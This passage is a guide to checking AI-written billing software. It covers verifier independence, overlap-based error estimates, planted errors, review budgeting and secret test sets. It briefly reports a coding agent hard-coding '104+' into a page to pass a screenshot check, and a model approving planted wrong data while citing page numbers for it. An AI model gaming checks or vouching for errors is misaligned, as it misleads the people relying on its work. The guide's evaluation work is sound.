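*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) is a conceptual paper about security software that AI systems write, defend and attack. It separates three human roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor sets limits and audits samples, and an accountable owner decides what the system is for and answers for the result. In the billing firm, the head of finance is the accountable owner. A model may draft a change to the requirements, but only the owner may approve it.

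Ghanem argues that separate organisations can no longer count as independent if their models share training data or ancestry, and proposes measuring each pair of builder and verifier:

ρ = miss rate on the builder's own errors / miss rate on errors that someone else planted

If the two rates are equal, ρ is 1. Suppose the firm eventually learns of 20 errors in the agent's code, 8 of which the AI reviewer had missed. The accountant plants 20 others, and the reviewer misses 4. The miss rates are 40% and 20%, so ρ is 2. With so few errors, the difference could easily be due to chance, and ρ can also exceed 1 because the planted errors were easier to find. Giving the same 40 errors to an unrelated reviewer would help separate these explanations. If that reviewer also misses twice as many of the agent's errors as planted ones, the agent's errors are probably harder to find.

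Ghanem recommends a separate figure for each type of error and a new measurement whenever either model changes. The paper reports no experiment, so we don't yet know how well ρ works in practice.

### Estimating what remains from overlap

Two reviewers who work separately can give a rough idea of how many errors both have missed. If there are *e* errors and the reviewers find shares *p* and *q* of them, they find *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe*. If they work independently, both find *c* = *pqe*, so

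*e* = *a* × *b* / *c*

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces this formula to George Pólya, who proposed it for proofreaders in 1975. If the support agent finds 20 errors in the billing module, the accountant finds 15, and 5 errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together they have found 30 different errors, so about 30 remain.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of errors in common, which is small. With 3 in common the estimate would be 100, and with 8 it would be about 38. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small samples, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, which produces 55 here instead of 60.

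The same method can estimate how many rules a specification leaves out, because the accountant wrote a list of rules without seeing the specification. If the specification has 24 rules, the accountant's list has 15, and they share 9, the estimated total is 40. The two lists contain 30 different rules, so about ten more are probably missing from both.

These estimates are too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the module has 100 errors, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 involve a tax rule that neither reviewer knows. Each reviewer finds half of the easy ones, so each reports 20, and 10 appear in both reports. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is the number of easy errors. The reviewers have found 30 different errors between them, so they would expect 10 more, but 70 remain.

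Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate sample. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites that work and a 2004 review of ten years of research, and says the method fails when the inspectors are not independent of each other.

Theodoro tested the method by estimating how many actions AI agents had taken when several logs had each lost some records. With two logs that had failed in the same outage, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which missed different actions, raised this to 269. (Another 23 planned runs had technical faults.) In related simulations, the method often failed with no sign of trouble in its output. For billing, comparing invoices with bank statements would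 be a better second check than reading the code again.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If 5 of the support agent's 20 findings were false alarms that the accountant did not share, the estimate should be 15 × 15 / 5 = 45. Telling one reviewer to look at tax and the other at refunds would leave almost no overlap and greatly inflate the estimate. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same error. Even without such mistakes, the uncertainty can be large. According to Theodoro, one attempt to count labelling errors from the overlap between AI judges produced valid ranges that were too wide to improve on a simple count.

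### Planting errors on purpose

The firm can also insert errors it knows about. If the reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, they have caught 75%. If they also found 30 real errors at that rate, the code had about 40 real errors, and about 10 remain. These estimates are too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. The firm should suspect this if the overlap method estimates 60 real errors in the same code.

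Mutation testing automates the planting of faults. A program makes faulty copies of the module, like those in TestSuiteBench. One copy might count a day too many after an upgrade, and another might lack the check for an earlier payment. If a copy passes the tests, a test is usually missing, though some changes don't affect what the module does. Fawcett's tool used this method on tests for 64 parts of a shopping application. Of these tests, 32 caught a change, 14 were too weak, and 18 could not run without services such as a live database.

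Mutation changes existing code, so it is a poor guide to omissions. If a module has no code for discounts, there is nothing to change. Someone can instead plant an omission by hand, by removing the discount feature from a module that handles discounts correctly, and see whether anyone notices.

Planted errors can also expose a verifier that barely checks. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers added deliberate mistakes to data that people had copied from published documents, then asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed every swapped row and column, and it cited page numbers in support of those wrong entries. Newer models may do much better, but a firm would have to test its own verifier to find out.

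It helps to plant several kinds of error and report the detection rate for each. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered some numbers so that they contradicted a paper's own results and reversed the stated conclusions of others. The number of errors per document matters too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 91% of security flaws in C files with one flaw but only 39% in files with nine. A detection rate measured on files with one planted error would therefore be far too high for code with many flaws.

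### Where to spend the effort

A second set of criteria is most valuable where an error would be costly and the specification probably leaves something out. Haeri and Ghelichi found no benefit on programming tasks whose descriptions were already complete. Ghanem lists five things to consider:

- how much harm an error would do
- whether someone can undo it
- whether there is time for a person to review it
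- whether an independent check exists
- whether an attacker can influence the input

Charges, refunds and repeated payments rank high on this list. The layout of an invoice ranks low, and ordinary tests are enough for it.

The accountant can't read every invoice either. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of errors among the outputs that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − share of errors selected for review) / (1 − share of outputs reviewed)

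Suppose 50 of 1,000 invoices in a trial run are wrong, and the accountant has time to check 200. If the accountant checks invoices with discounts, plan changes or failed payments, those 200 might include 30 of the errors, leaving 20 in the other 800, or 2.5%. A random 200 would include only about 10 errors, leaving about 40 in the other 800, or 5%, the same rate as before the check. In either case, more errors will remain overall if the accountant misses some in the 200 checked.

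Checks may cost little to write and run. In Luan's gdal run, the validator used about 2% of the credits and the implementer 97%, so almost all the extra money went on acting on what the checks found. McCarthy suggests that a team spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on running models. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 per engineer per month and doubts the method would be worthwhile for him at that price.

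The firm can decide whether to stop reviewing by comparing the cost of another review with the harm it would probably prevent. If a third reviewer costs $3,000 and is likely to find a quarter of the 30 remaining errors, the review pays for itself when the errors found would have cost more than $400 each on average. The firm could justify spending far more on review to catch an error that would charge ten thousand customers twice.

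A drop in new findings is weak evidence on its own that few errors remain, because the reviewers may have run out of ideas. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, models typically reported three or four flaws in a file with nine, so a short list doesn't mean the file has few errors. It is better to stop when a new reviewer with new cases catches most of the errors planted for that review and finds nothing else serious.

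The tester should decide how to handle each false alarm, because a coding agent will often build whatever satisfies the check. In one of Fawcett's trials, a reference screenshot had captured an animated counter mid-count, at "104+", and the agent wrote "104+" into the page as permanent text. If the tester keeps the case that requires tax before the discount, the agent will reorder the invoice needlessly. The tester should delete or loosen such a case and record why. If the false alarm came from a sensible misreading, the product manager should also reword the specification.

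### Why secret cases wear out

Secret cases measure how the module handles situations the agent has not prepared for. Once the agent repairs the module in response to a case, that case can only show whether the repair worked.

Suppose the module passes 34 of 40 secret cases. The tester describes the six failures, the agent fixes them, and the module passes all 40. The firm can't conclude that the module now handles every such situation, because the fixes were aimed at these cases. On 40 new cases of the same kind, it might pass 36. With so few cases, even the improvement from 34 to 36 could be due to chance.

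General descriptions slow this down because they make the agent repair a whole class of errors, but they don't prevent it. Even a score alone reveals some information about the cases. If the firm asks for twenty versions of the module and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will have scored highest partly because it happened to suit those 40 cases.

The tester should record how often each case has influenced the code. Cases that have influenced it can move into the open test suite, where they still catch errors that come back. The tester should keep a separate set unused until just before release, then run it once. Ghanem also advises keeping sets of known errors secret and rotating them, since anyone who learns their contents can prepare for them.

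A program can replace used cases with little effort by choosing new dates, prices and discounts under the same rules. This prevents the agent from fitting particular numbers, but every new case still tests a situation that the first criteria writers thought of. The firm needs new people or new records to find other omissions. A tax adviser might write the next set, and the support agent can add situations from recent complaints. When people judge results by reading them, they should also regrade a few old invoices, because their criteria may have drifted since the last round.
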